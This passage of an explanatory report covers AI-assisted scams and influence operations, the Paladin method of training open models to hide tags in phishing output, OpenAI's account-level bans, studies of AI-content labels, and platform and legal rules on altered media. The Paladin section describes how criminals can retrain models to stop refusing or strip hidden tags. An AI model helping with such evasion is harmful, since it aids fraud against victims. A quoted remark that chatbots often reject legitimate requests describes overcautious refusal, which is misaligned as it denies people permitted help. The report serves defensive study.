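Refusal rates may be quite different now, because newer models have replaced the ones Reuters tested and Google said it had added safeguards to Gemini after hearing the results. Even a plain request for a phishing email can be honest, because companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as a test. The security firm Proofpoint told Reuters that its clients sent millions of these in a year. Willner called the chatbots' defences against fraud "deeply imperfect", because they often reject legitimate requests and answer illegitimate ones.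 He said companies have to balance the two errors to keep their products competitive.

Better refusals would also fail to stop much of what scammers use chatbots for, because a model has no reason to refuse a request to translate "I had a lovely time talking to you yesterday". Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable answers to their victims' questions.

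### Paladin: marking the output

Refusals offer even less protection once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because a criminal can retrain the model to stop refusing. *Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting such a model write phishing emails but training it to hide a tag in them. An ordinary watermark marks everything a model writes, whereas this tag should appear only in phishing. Finding the tag would therefore indicate both that a machine wrote the email and that somebody had asked for phishing.

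The method has five steps:

1. Before releasing the model, the developer collects requests for phishing emails with matching answers, and inserts a tag into each answer. In the main tests, the tag was an invisible character after "Dear" or "Subject".
2. The developer adds harmless requests and answers, such as marketing emails, without tags.
3. The developer trains the model on both sets, so that it learns when to add the tag.
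4. A criminal downloads the finished model and uses it to write phishing.
5. A mail filter searches incoming messages for the tag.

The last step, searching the test emails for the invisible character, took less than a second. ChatSpamDetector, a filter that queries a language model about each email, took between five and seven and a half minutes.

Pang and colleagues trained the model in three ways. Paladin-base trains it to copy example answers. Paladin-core shows it pairs of answers, one with the tag and one without, and trains it to prefer the right one. Paladin-pro has it write twelve answers to each request and rewards correct tagging. Paladin-core and Paladin-pro also keep the model's behaviour close to the original, so that criminals are less likely to notice the change.

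When the request contained the words "phishing email", the filter found Paladin-base's tag in almost all the phishing and almost none of the harmless mail. A criminal can easily leave those words out, so the researchers also tested phishing requests without them. The ranges below cover four settings for how much of the model the training could change.

| Share of phishing detected when the request didn't mention phishing | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
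|---|---|---|---|
| Paladin-base | 0.4–14% | 0.8–5% | 1–8% |
| Paladin-core | 44–92% | 82–99% | 35–43% |
| Paladin-pro | 29–43% | 37–55% | 30–36% |
| ChatSpamDetector | 81% | 82% | 44% |

Paladin-base failed partly because its training data left phishing emails untagged wherever the request omitted the two-word phrase. The model learned to react to that phrase rather than to the purpose of the email.

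Paladin-core's results on LLaMA 3 are close to worthless, even though they look like the best in the table. In the main test, that version also led the filter to flag more than 80% of harmless emails. If the filter flags 99% of phishing emails and 80% of harmless ones, a phishing email is only about 1.2 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one.

The tag is also easy to remove, since the simple cleaning that Shill and Nandi tested would delete the invisible character. Pang and colleagues also tried spreading the tag through the choice of words, as a watermark does. In tests on LLaMA 2, this detected 71% to 85% of phishing, but the filter then had to run a language model over every email, which took away the method's main advantage.

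Pang and colleagues retrained the model on 250 untagged phishing emails to imitate a criminal adapting it. Detection of the invisible character fell by more than 30%, but the word-choice tags mostly survived. They concede that a criminal who knows about the tags can easily remove them with further training.

Even a tag that nobody could remove would be absent from phishing that people or other models wrote. The share of all phishing that a filter could catch this way is

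share that AI wrote × share of that from tagged models × share of that with a readable tag

If AI wrote 80% of phishing, 10% of that came from models that tag their text, and the filter could read 90% of the tags, the filter would catch 7.2% of all phishing (the first three figures are invented). The share from models that tag their text might stay low for years, because criminals can keep using the untagged models already in circulation.

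Paladin doesn't solve the payment reminder problem either. If the thief's request reads exactly like the gym's, the model has to tag both messages or neither.

### Evidence from the whole account

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can look beyond a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, and think finding misuse afterwards is a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. An investigator can judge an account's requests together, even if there are hundreds, and check whether the text has turned up in a real attack, such as a disinformation campaign on social media.

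An example with invented figures shows how much this can help. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and that each of these requests is more common among scammers:

| Request | Times as common among scammers | Chance that the account is a scammer's, with this request and those above |
|---|---|---|
| A payment reminder | 3 | 0.03% |
| Messages in the names of several unrelated companies | 50 | 1.5% |
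| An image of a forged passport | 100 | 60% |

No single request in the table would identify a scammer, since even the forged passport alone would give only a 1% chance. The figures assume the three signs are independent, but real ones probably overlap. Even at 60%, four in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest people, so the company should have somebody investigate before banning anyone.

### What gave banned accounts away

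OpenAI has published detailed accounts of the users it has banned. The first four cases below come from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and the last from *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026).

| Operation and likely origin | What the users asked for | Evidence of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency, Cambodia | Adverts, romantic messages, translations | A user gave "scammer" as an occupation, and daily reports estimated how much to take from each victim |
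| Fake law firms, Cambodia | Mostly translations of messages to and from victims | Forged lawyers' documents, no sign of licences, and street addresses that don't appear to exist |
| "Nimbus Hub Consulting", China | Emails offering paid consulting to US officials and analysts | A fake company, hidden locations and a request for help with face-swapping software |
| Articles about African politics, Russia | Commentary and social media posts | A lead from Meta, a manager's instructions in Russian, and a scholar who doesn't seem to exist |
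| Investment, romance and other scams, Cambodia | Fake personas, messages, translations | A lead from WhatsApp, forged passports, and records of workers' debts and fines |

The Nimbus Hub emails pose much the same problem as the payment reminder. OpenAI acknowledges that the requests sometimes looked like plausible recruitment mail. But Nimbus Hub was supposedly in Hong Kong, while its staff wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. They also hid their location with VPNs. A real Hong Kong consultancy might employ people on the mainland, and plenty of honest customers use VPNs. OpenAI concluded only that the users' behaviour indicated a "possible intention" to recruit people for a foreign power, and it found no evidence that anyone had replied.

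Some of the strongest evidence in these cases came from text, much of which the victims never saw. Scammers used ChatGPT for office work, and their staff records and reports to managers described the fraud more openly than any message to a victim. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes another group that had ChatGPT polish its work reports, and those reports revealed how the group kept its operation secret.

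An extreme case is a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign material. A filter that examined only propaganda and scam messages would have flagged little.

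Another user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI was able to find out about the campaign because it had access to the user's other requests.

Published text can still be a useful place to start. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank whose website contained copied academic papers with false attributions.

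Across these cases, users' behavior over many requests seems to have mattered most. Technical details such as VPNs and time zones mainly supported suspicions based on other evidence, and a single message to a victim was rarely enough to decide a case. This ranking is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't say how much each piece of evidence counted towards a ban, and it may have found some of it only after it began investigating.

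The leads from Meta and WhatsApp suggest that an AI company can see only so much by itself. Messaging services and social networks can see which accounts contact strangers and which ones victims report, while the AI company sees the drafts and the office work. Scammers may also divide the drafting between AI companies. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI says it was finding more groups that appeared to use several AI models, so each provider might see only part of an operation. The Chinese user's reports also mentioned models running on the operation's own hardware.

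These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. A careful thief who asks for one payment reminder and keeps the accounts in a spreadsheet would probably not be among them. The case studies also omit how many honest customers lost their accounts by mistake. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody outside the AI companies had reliable evidence of how well this monitoring worked. There are now many more examples, but outsiders still can't use them to calculate how often the monitoring misses misuse or wrongly flags honest customers.

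## What do readers do when told that AI made something?

Platforms often leave a suspicious post up and add a label. A *process-based label*, such as "AI-generated", describes how the content was made, while a *harm-based label*, such as "misleading", warns that it may deceive or hurt people. Readers who see a process-based label have to work out for themselves what it means for the truth of the post.

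### Comparing the two kinds of label

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post implied that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Some saw the post alone, while others saw it with a small banner under the image.

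People first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then did some unrelated tasks to take their minds off the post and its label, and finally rated how far they believed its claim. The researchers report the effect of each label in standard deviations:

effect = (average belief with the label − average belief without it) / standard deviation of belief

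If belief scores followed a bell curve, an effect of −0.14 would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th.

The first experiment, with 3,223 people, used labels modelled on those of real platforms and policy proposals. The second, with 4,356 people, built its labels from separate parts. A label could say that the image was "generated using artificial intelligence", say that it was "edited or digitally altered", or say neither. It could also warn that the image "could mislead people".

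| Experiment | Label | What the label told readers | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI-generated | AI generated the media | −0.14 |
| First | Manipulated | Somebody altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | −0.27 |
| First | False | Independent fact-checkers reviewed the media | −0.23 |
| Second | Misleading and altered | Digital editing, and could mislead | −0.28 |
| Second | Misleading and AI-generated | AI generated it, and could mislead | −0.34 |

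In the first experiment, the label "manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. The difference between "false" and "AI-generated" was smaller and not statistically significant. A fourth label, "artificial", also lowered belief.

The two kinds of cue had more similar effects in the second experiment. On average, mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18, and warning that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.14. These averages include labels that combined both cues. They suggest that each cue alone lowered belief by a little over 0.2, and that adding the other lowered it by only about another 0.1.

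People also seemed to take the process label as a sign of whether the content was true. In the second experiment, they rated "AI-generated" slightly more helpful than "misleading" for judging this, although in the first they rated it less helpful than the other labels.

The plain AI label had no significant effect on sharing, liking, commenting or looking for more information in either experiment. In the first experiment, the other three labels reduced sharing and liking. People may share a picture because it is funny or concerns them, whether or not they believe it. But the experiments measured only what people said they would do, and some participants admitted they hadn't noticed the banner at first.

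Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which engagement with AI-labelled content fell. Such a drop would give honest creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, while people who meant to deceive would not disclose it anyway.

Every image in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so it counted as an improvement whenever a label made people believe an image less. A label that made people doubt everything they saw would have looked just as successful as one that helped them recognise fakes.

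### What happens to true content

In the first study in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 news stories, eight true and eight false. For each story, participants saw a headline written either by a person or by ChatGPT. Depending on the group, the researchers labelled all the AI headlines as AI-generated, labelled only some of them, wrongly labelled some human headlines, or used no labels. In a fifth group, they labelled the false headlines as false.

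When the researchers labelled all the AI headlines, perceived accuracy fell by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. Wrongly labelling human-written headlines as AI also lowered their ratings for accuracy and sharing, by 0.12 to 0.20 points. Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones, so the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

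These effects are small. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, a gap six times the size of the AI label's effect. The "false" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points. It also helped readers tell true headlines from false ones because it appeared only on false ones, whereas the AI label lowered ratings of both.

The second study, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, looked at what readers thought "AI-generated" meant. The researchers told one group that AI had only improved the clarity and style of a journalist's article, a second that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. A fourth group saw the label without an explanation.

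The label significantly lowered ratings only in the group told that AI had done everything and the group given no explanation. Readers seem to assume that AI did all the work unless told otherwise. An "AI-generated" label with no explanation would therefore suggest that people who only used a chatbot to correct their grammar hadn't written the text at all.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test with images. The study showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and EU. The posts combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images, covering all four combinations. For example, one paired a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series with an AI image, and another paired a false report of an unknown species at Chernobyl with a human-made image. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct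 labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some misplaced labels.

Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, which they correctly judged false 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They appear to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim.

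To measure whether people had become better at telling true from false overall, the researchers used a score called sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims believed) − *z*(share of false claims believed)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who believes true and false content equally often gets a *d′* of 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was only just significant. For a reader with no general tendency to believe or doubt, this would mean being right about 59% of the time without labels and 58% with them.

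Whether labels correct more mistakes than they cause in a real feed depends on how many AI-illustrated posts are false. As a simplified, invented example, suppose 100 people each see 1,000 such posts, of which 100 are false, and a label makes three of the 100 people switch from belief to doubt on each post, true or false. The label would correct 300 mistaken judgements and create 2,700 new ones. Wrongly doubting a television announcement may matter much less than believing an invented riot, but a platform that labels everything made with AI causes new mistakes as well as correcting existing ones.

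### Do posts without a label seem more real?

Once people know that a platform labels AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that somebody has checked the post. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*. The inference would be a mistake, because platforms leave many AI images unlabeled.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users. Each user saw 12 Instagram-style posts, half with genuine photographs and half with AI images, and rated whether the event shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label. The labels read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other, but the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the study didn't cleanly compare labels about process with labels about harm.

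Both labels made the images they appeared on seem less authentic, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. People who had seen labels on other images found unlabeled images slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect.

Part of this side effect may be welcome, because the increase was statistically significant only for genuine photographs, which people should believe. The increase for unlabeled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance. But the difference between the two increases was not significant either, and the study was too small to settle whether the effect differs between real and AI images.

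Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on headlines without a label, but this is compatible with the German result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the German increase was 0.019, which is within the range of effects consistent with Altay and Gilardi's second study (about −0.008 to 0.022), so they could easily have missed an effect that small.

The German figures also give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling does more good than harm. A label lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on the same scale. If the platform labels a share *c* of AI fakes, the average change across all fakes is

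change = −0.09 × *c* + 0.019 × (1 − *c*)

This is negative when *c* is above about 17%, which means that fakes become less convincing on average. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labelled 33% of the realistic fakes, which is above that threshold. The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same however many labels people see, and that all fakes are equally harmful. The second assumption probably overstates the benefit of labels, because somebody who plans to do serious damage has more reason to remove the marks that trigger a label.

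Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result for human-made images points to a problem that even perfect AI labels wouldn't solve. An old photograph of a flood with a false caption would correctly get no AI label, and the lack of a label may make readers more likely to believe the caption.

An AI label might raise belief in a claim if readers think machines are neutral or accurate. Altay and Gilardi describe an earlier Dutch experiment in which journalists preferred articles labelled as human-written, but other readers tended to prefer those labelled as computer-generated. The newer experiments in the US, UK and Germany found that AI labels lowered belief or left it unchanged, but readers who trust AI more could respond differently.

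### Doubting a message and still being persuaded

An AI label on a political message might affect whether a reader trusts the author, believes a particular claim, or supports the policy it argues for. These judgements can change separately. Someone who distrusts chatbots might still accept that colleges make money from their athletes, and someone who doubts one statistic in an argument for paying athletes might find the rest convincing.

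In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether being told that AI wrote an argument changes how much it persuades people. They asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. Everyone then read an argument for that policy written by GPT-4o and rated their support again. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the argument, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

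Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference (an estimated +0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96). Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

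Of those told that AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it, so this wasn't because people ignored or disbelieved the label. Older participants were an exception, responding less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

The researchers chose policies that few people had firm views on, and asked GPT-4o for arguments based on evidence and expert opinion. Readers can weigh such an argument without trusting its author, but it is harder to judge a picture of an event that way. The label also described the AI as an "expert", which is more flattering than the labels on most platforms.

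*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it.

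The label's small effect on accuracy ratings may explain why support didn't change. Suppose an article that readers rate at 70 out of 100 for accuracy raises support by 9.7 points, and this effect is proportional to the rating. If a label lowers the rating to 66, a drop similar in size to the British one, the article would still raise support by 9.1 points. Gallegos and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of three points, so it would probably have missed one of 0.6. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure support before people read the article, and views on basic income may have been too settled for one article to change.

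Half of the British participants saw a short explanation of generative AI before reading the article. Judging from the published averages, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in this group, compared with 0.24 in the other. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, labels may have less effect now than in 2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

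### Knowing that a video is fake

A label can also convince people that something is fake without removing its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a genuine recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different face. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Before the video, people saw no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was one.

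Afterwards they rated whether the video was fake and whether the official was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). These are the averages from the second experiment, which had between 34 and 48 people in each group:

| Video | Warning | "It is a deepfake" | "He is guilty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out | None | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Deepfake | None | 0.27 | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.18 | 0.73 |
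| Deepfake | Specific | 1.88 | 0.62 |
| Genuine | None | 0.33 | 2.18 |
| Genuine | Specific, and wrong | 0.97 | 1.29 |

The specific warning was much better than the general one at convincing people that the deepfake was fake, but little better at reducing their belief in the official's guilt. Compared with the control video, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning. More than a third of its influence therefore remained, and the researchers found that it influenced even people who said they believed the warning.

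The whole story was fictional, so some viewers may have treated the video as a clue to the plot rather than as worthless evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this sort of explanation. But a follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, again found that a specific warning only partly reduced a fake accusation's effect on judgements of guilt. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports similar damage to support for politicians.

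The last row of the table shows the opposite risk. People who were wrongly warned that the genuine confession was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 among those who saw it without a warning. An official caught on a real recording would benefit from getting a platform to label it as AI-generated.

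## What do platform rules and laws turn on?

Before a platform can label a post or a court can punish the person who wrote it, there has to be a rule that defines which posts qualify. Facebook's rule against manipulated video used to apply only when someone had used AI. In 2023 a user got around it with a crude edit of real footage.

### The altered Biden video

In October 2022, US President Joe Biden voted with his adult granddaughter, and the two exchanged "I Voted" stickers. Biden placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted seven seconds of this footage, edited to loop the moment when his hand touched her chest. A song with a sexual lyric played over the clip, and the caption called Biden a "sick pedophile". The post had fewer than 30 views, but other copies of the clip had gone viral that January.

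Another user reported the post, and Meta, which owns Facebook, left it up. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review such decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations don't. In the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the members agreed with Meta that the post did not break the rule, which had several conditions:

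| Condition for removing a post | The Biden clip |
|---|---|
| It is a video | Yes |
| Somebody made or altered it with AI | No, somebody looped real footage |
| It shows a person saying words they never said | No, it shows an action |
| An average viewer wouldn't notice the editing and would probably believe the result | Most members thought the loop was obvious, but a minority thought the clip could still mislead |

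Even if the user had generated the same seven seconds with an AI tool, the third condition would have kept the clip outside the rule, because Biden would still not have spoken in it.

The Oversight Board called the rule "incoherent" and objected to each of its limits. Meta said that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos of speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true. It also saw no reason to leave out audio, which gives people fewer clues that something is fake. One published version of the rule stated its test backwards, covering videos likely to make viewers believe that AI had produced them.

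The experts whom the Board consulted agreed almost unanimously that the rule should not depend on whether AI was used. Edits made without AI were more common at the time and could mislead people just as well, and most phones come with editing tools. The Board added that platforms could not distinguish AI alterations from others at scale. That objection is weaker now that several AI companies watermark their images and video, but watermarks would not have helped platforms detect the looped clip.

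The Board also complained that Meta had not said what harm the rule was meant to prevent. Under the human-rights standards the Board applies, protecting people's right to vote can justify restricting speech, but stopping them from being misled is not enough by itself.

The Board still wanted Meta to consider how a video was made, not only its effects. It pointed out that moderators are less likely to be biased or misinformed when checking whether a video was altered than when checking whether a political claim is true. Under its preferred rule, Meta would treat all methods of alteration alike and also consider whether the result could mislead. In this report's terms, the rule combines provenance with a judgement about harm, without an authorship test.

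The Board made three recommendations:

1. Meta should cover audio as well as video, actions as well as speech, and every method of alteration.
2. It should name the harms it wants to prevent, such as interference with voting.
3. It should stop removing altered media that breaks no other rule. Instead, it should label the media as significantly altered and possibly misleading, on every identical copy.

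The Board left photographs out for now because Meta might be able to label only a few of them, which would make the rest look trustworthy. Pawelczyk and colleagues later measured a small effect of this kind. Some Board members wanted the Biden clip removed. They argued that false evidence of a serious crime is not protected speech and that a label would not prevent the harm.

### What Meta changed

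Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden*, updated in April 2024, commits the company to carrying out all three recommendations in full. Meta planned to start labelling AI content in May and, in July, to stop removing posts solely under the old rule. It had also surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82% favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they never said.

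But Meta's main new label, "Made with AI", still depended on machine authorship. As Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains, it now reads "AI Info". The looped Biden clip would not qualify for it. The clip could get only a second, more prominent label, which Meta reserves for digitally created or altered media with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. By 2025 Meta had three labels:

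| Label | What triggers it | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | AI made or altered the content | Software adds it to still images that contain a standard AI marker, but users have to disclose AI video and audio themselves |
| High-Risk | Somebody digitally created or altered the content, and it is especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter | Meta's policy staff add it after someone refers the post to them |
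| High-Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs of AI | The same |

The first label depends on how a post was made, the second mainly on the harm it could do, and the third on both. Meta doesn't show a post to fewer people because of any of these labels, but users who try to reshare a high-risk post see a warning first.

### The Philippine protest footage

In March 2025, Philippine authorities sent former president Rodrigo Duterte to the Netherlands to face charges of crimes against humanity at the International Criminal Court. A few days later, a Facebook user reshared a video of a large protest in Serbia that had nothing to do with Duterte. Somebody had added the text "Netherland", chants of "Duterte!" and a Filipino patriotic song. The original post had about 100,000 views.

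In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* (November 2025), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video should stay up but found that Meta should have given it a High-Risk label. The footage looked real, somebody had digitally altered it, and it misled people about a major political event while many similar videos were spreading. The decision does not depend on whether anyone used AI. The pictures were genuine, so a test of authorship would have detected little.

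Meta said it did not add the label because nobody had referred the post to its policy staff and because the next Philippine election was two months away, which left time for others to correct the story. The Oversight Board replied that the arrest of a former head of state was itself a critical event. It also noted that Meta's public rules did not say the label required a critical event.

Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false. Meta automatically copies such ratings only to almost identical posts, and the rated videos didn't have the patriotic song. The Board thought such a small change should not have mattered, but accepted that looser matching could put a "false" label on a video debunking the claim, because that video would contain the same footage.

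The Board asked Meta to explain its labels publicly, including what counts as a critical event. In Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025, updated February 2026), the company declined to change its public wording. It said critical events were only one factor, and that it would give staff more guidance on what counts as a matter of "public importance".

The High-Risk label avoids the gap that let the Biden clip through, but someone has to judge how risky each post is and how much its subject matters. Software can add an AI label to a marked image without that judgement. Meta used the High-Risk label sparingly and did not use it in this case.

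### A request for a separate AI rule

The Oversight Board's next major decision on the subject involved a video that AI had actually made. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views, and six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. In March 2026, the Board found that the video needed a High-Risk AI label.

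The Board also asked Meta to write separate rules for AI-generated content. These would cover labels, disclosure and records of origin, not which posts to remove, so they don't conflict with the Board's criticism of Meta two years earlier for singling out AI. The Board wanted them kept apart from the misinformation rules because much AI content isn't meant to deceive anyone. Board co-chair Khaled Mansour reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined the request in May 2026. Mansour also restates the Board's principle that neither AI authorship nor even being misleading is enough by itself to justify restricting speech.

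Meta eventually removed the Haifa video because of the accounts behind it. After the Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity and another for artificially boosting engagement. Meta could have used the same investigation to expose a page that posted only genuine footage with false captions.

### Laws that turn on machine authorship

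Lawmakers have made similar choices. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content and, in some cases, the people who use it to disclose that AI made it. China's labelling measures and California's AI Transparency Act impose related duties. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has ruled on AI voices in robocalls, which are automated mass calls.

| Law | Trigger | Main exceptions | Status in December 2026 |
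|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI generates or alters content, or talks to a person | Standard editing, obvious chatbots, personal use and some text that a human has reviewed | Applies from 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December for marking by older systems |
| China's labelling measures | AI generates text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes | A user can ask for a copy without a visible label, if the provider keeps a record | Took effect on 1 September 2025 |
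| California AI Transparency Act | A system with over a million monthly users generates images, video or sound | Text, and films, television or games that users did not create | Start moved from 1 January to 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms from 2027 |
| FCC ruling on robocalls | A call uses an artificial voice, including one made by AI | Emergencies, and calls that the recipient has agreed to receive | Took effect in February 2024 |

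The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page divides the EU duties between two groups. *Providers*, who develop AI systems or have them developed, must design chatbots so that people are informed they are talking to AI, and must put machine-readable marks in generated content. *Deployers*, who use AI systems for their work, must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts. A hidden watermark doesn't fulfil the deployer's duty, because readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software.

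Deciding which content needs a disclosure can take more judgement than checking who or what made it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, content is a deepfake only if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The intended audience matters. An AI-generated background in a film is unlikely to count, because cinema audiences don't expect the scenery to be real.

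The duty to disclose AI-written text applies only to text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. It doesn't apply if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing the text. Running a spell-checker doesn't count as review.

DC Weekly illustrates these limits. If the law had been in force in 2023 and had covered the site, the operators would have had to disclose that AI had rewritten their articles about NATO and Ukraine, unless they could show proper review. They would have had no such duty for the articles they had copied by hand earlier that year. The operators also invented the site's journalists, so they probably would not have added the notice even if the law had required it.

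Article 50's exception for personal use is also large. In an example from the European Commission, a private individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media does not have to label them. The duty applies only if the person regularly earns money this way or does it as part of a job. The provider of the AI tool still has to mark the output, but a person who posts a fake image of a colleague out of spite has no duty under Article 50 to disclose that it is fake, though other laws may punish the post.

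The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 that sets out how companies can comply with Article 50 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that don't sign have to prove in some other way that they comply, and may face more questions from regulators. Fines under the article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

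China's measures go further in using uncertain evidence. They require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden AI marks and to label a post as AI-generated if they find one. If there is no mark but the user says AI made the content, the label says it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a statement from the user, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it has to label the post as suspected AI content. A detector's mistake can therefore put an official-looking notice on a person's own work.

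California's law requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and sound, offer users a visible one, and give the public a free tool for checking whether content came from the provider's own system. The law does not cover text, where detection is weakest, so it does not affect phishing emails.

In January 2024, calls to New Hampshire voters used a clone of Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC then ruled that AI voices are "artificial" under a 1991 law that already required callers to get consent before using artificial or prerecorded voices. The law is therefore aimed at automated calling, whether the caller uses AI or a tape, and a live mimic who phoned people one at a time would not break this rule. The FCC fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under a different law, which forbids falsifying caller ID to cause harm.

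### Laws that turn on conduct or effect

Other laws depend on what someone does to other people. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. In the US, an FTC rule bans fake reviews, and the wire fraud law covers schemes that use electronic messages to get money by deception. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law from 2025, covers sexual images published without consent.

| Law | Trigger | Main exceptions | Status in December 2026 |
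|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5, on manipulation | An AI system distorts behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques and causes significant harm, or probably will | Lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising | Applies from 2 February 2025 |
| FTC rule on fake reviews | The reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or misrepresents the experience | Websites that only host reviews | Took effect on 21 October 2024 |
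| US wire fraud law | A person deliberately tries to get money or property by deception, using electronic communication | Honest mistakes, because the law requires intent | Dates from 1952 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A person publishes an intimate image, real or forged, without consent | Some medical, legal and law-enforcement uses, and matters of public concern | Criminal ban from May 2025, platforms' removal duty from 19 May 2026 |

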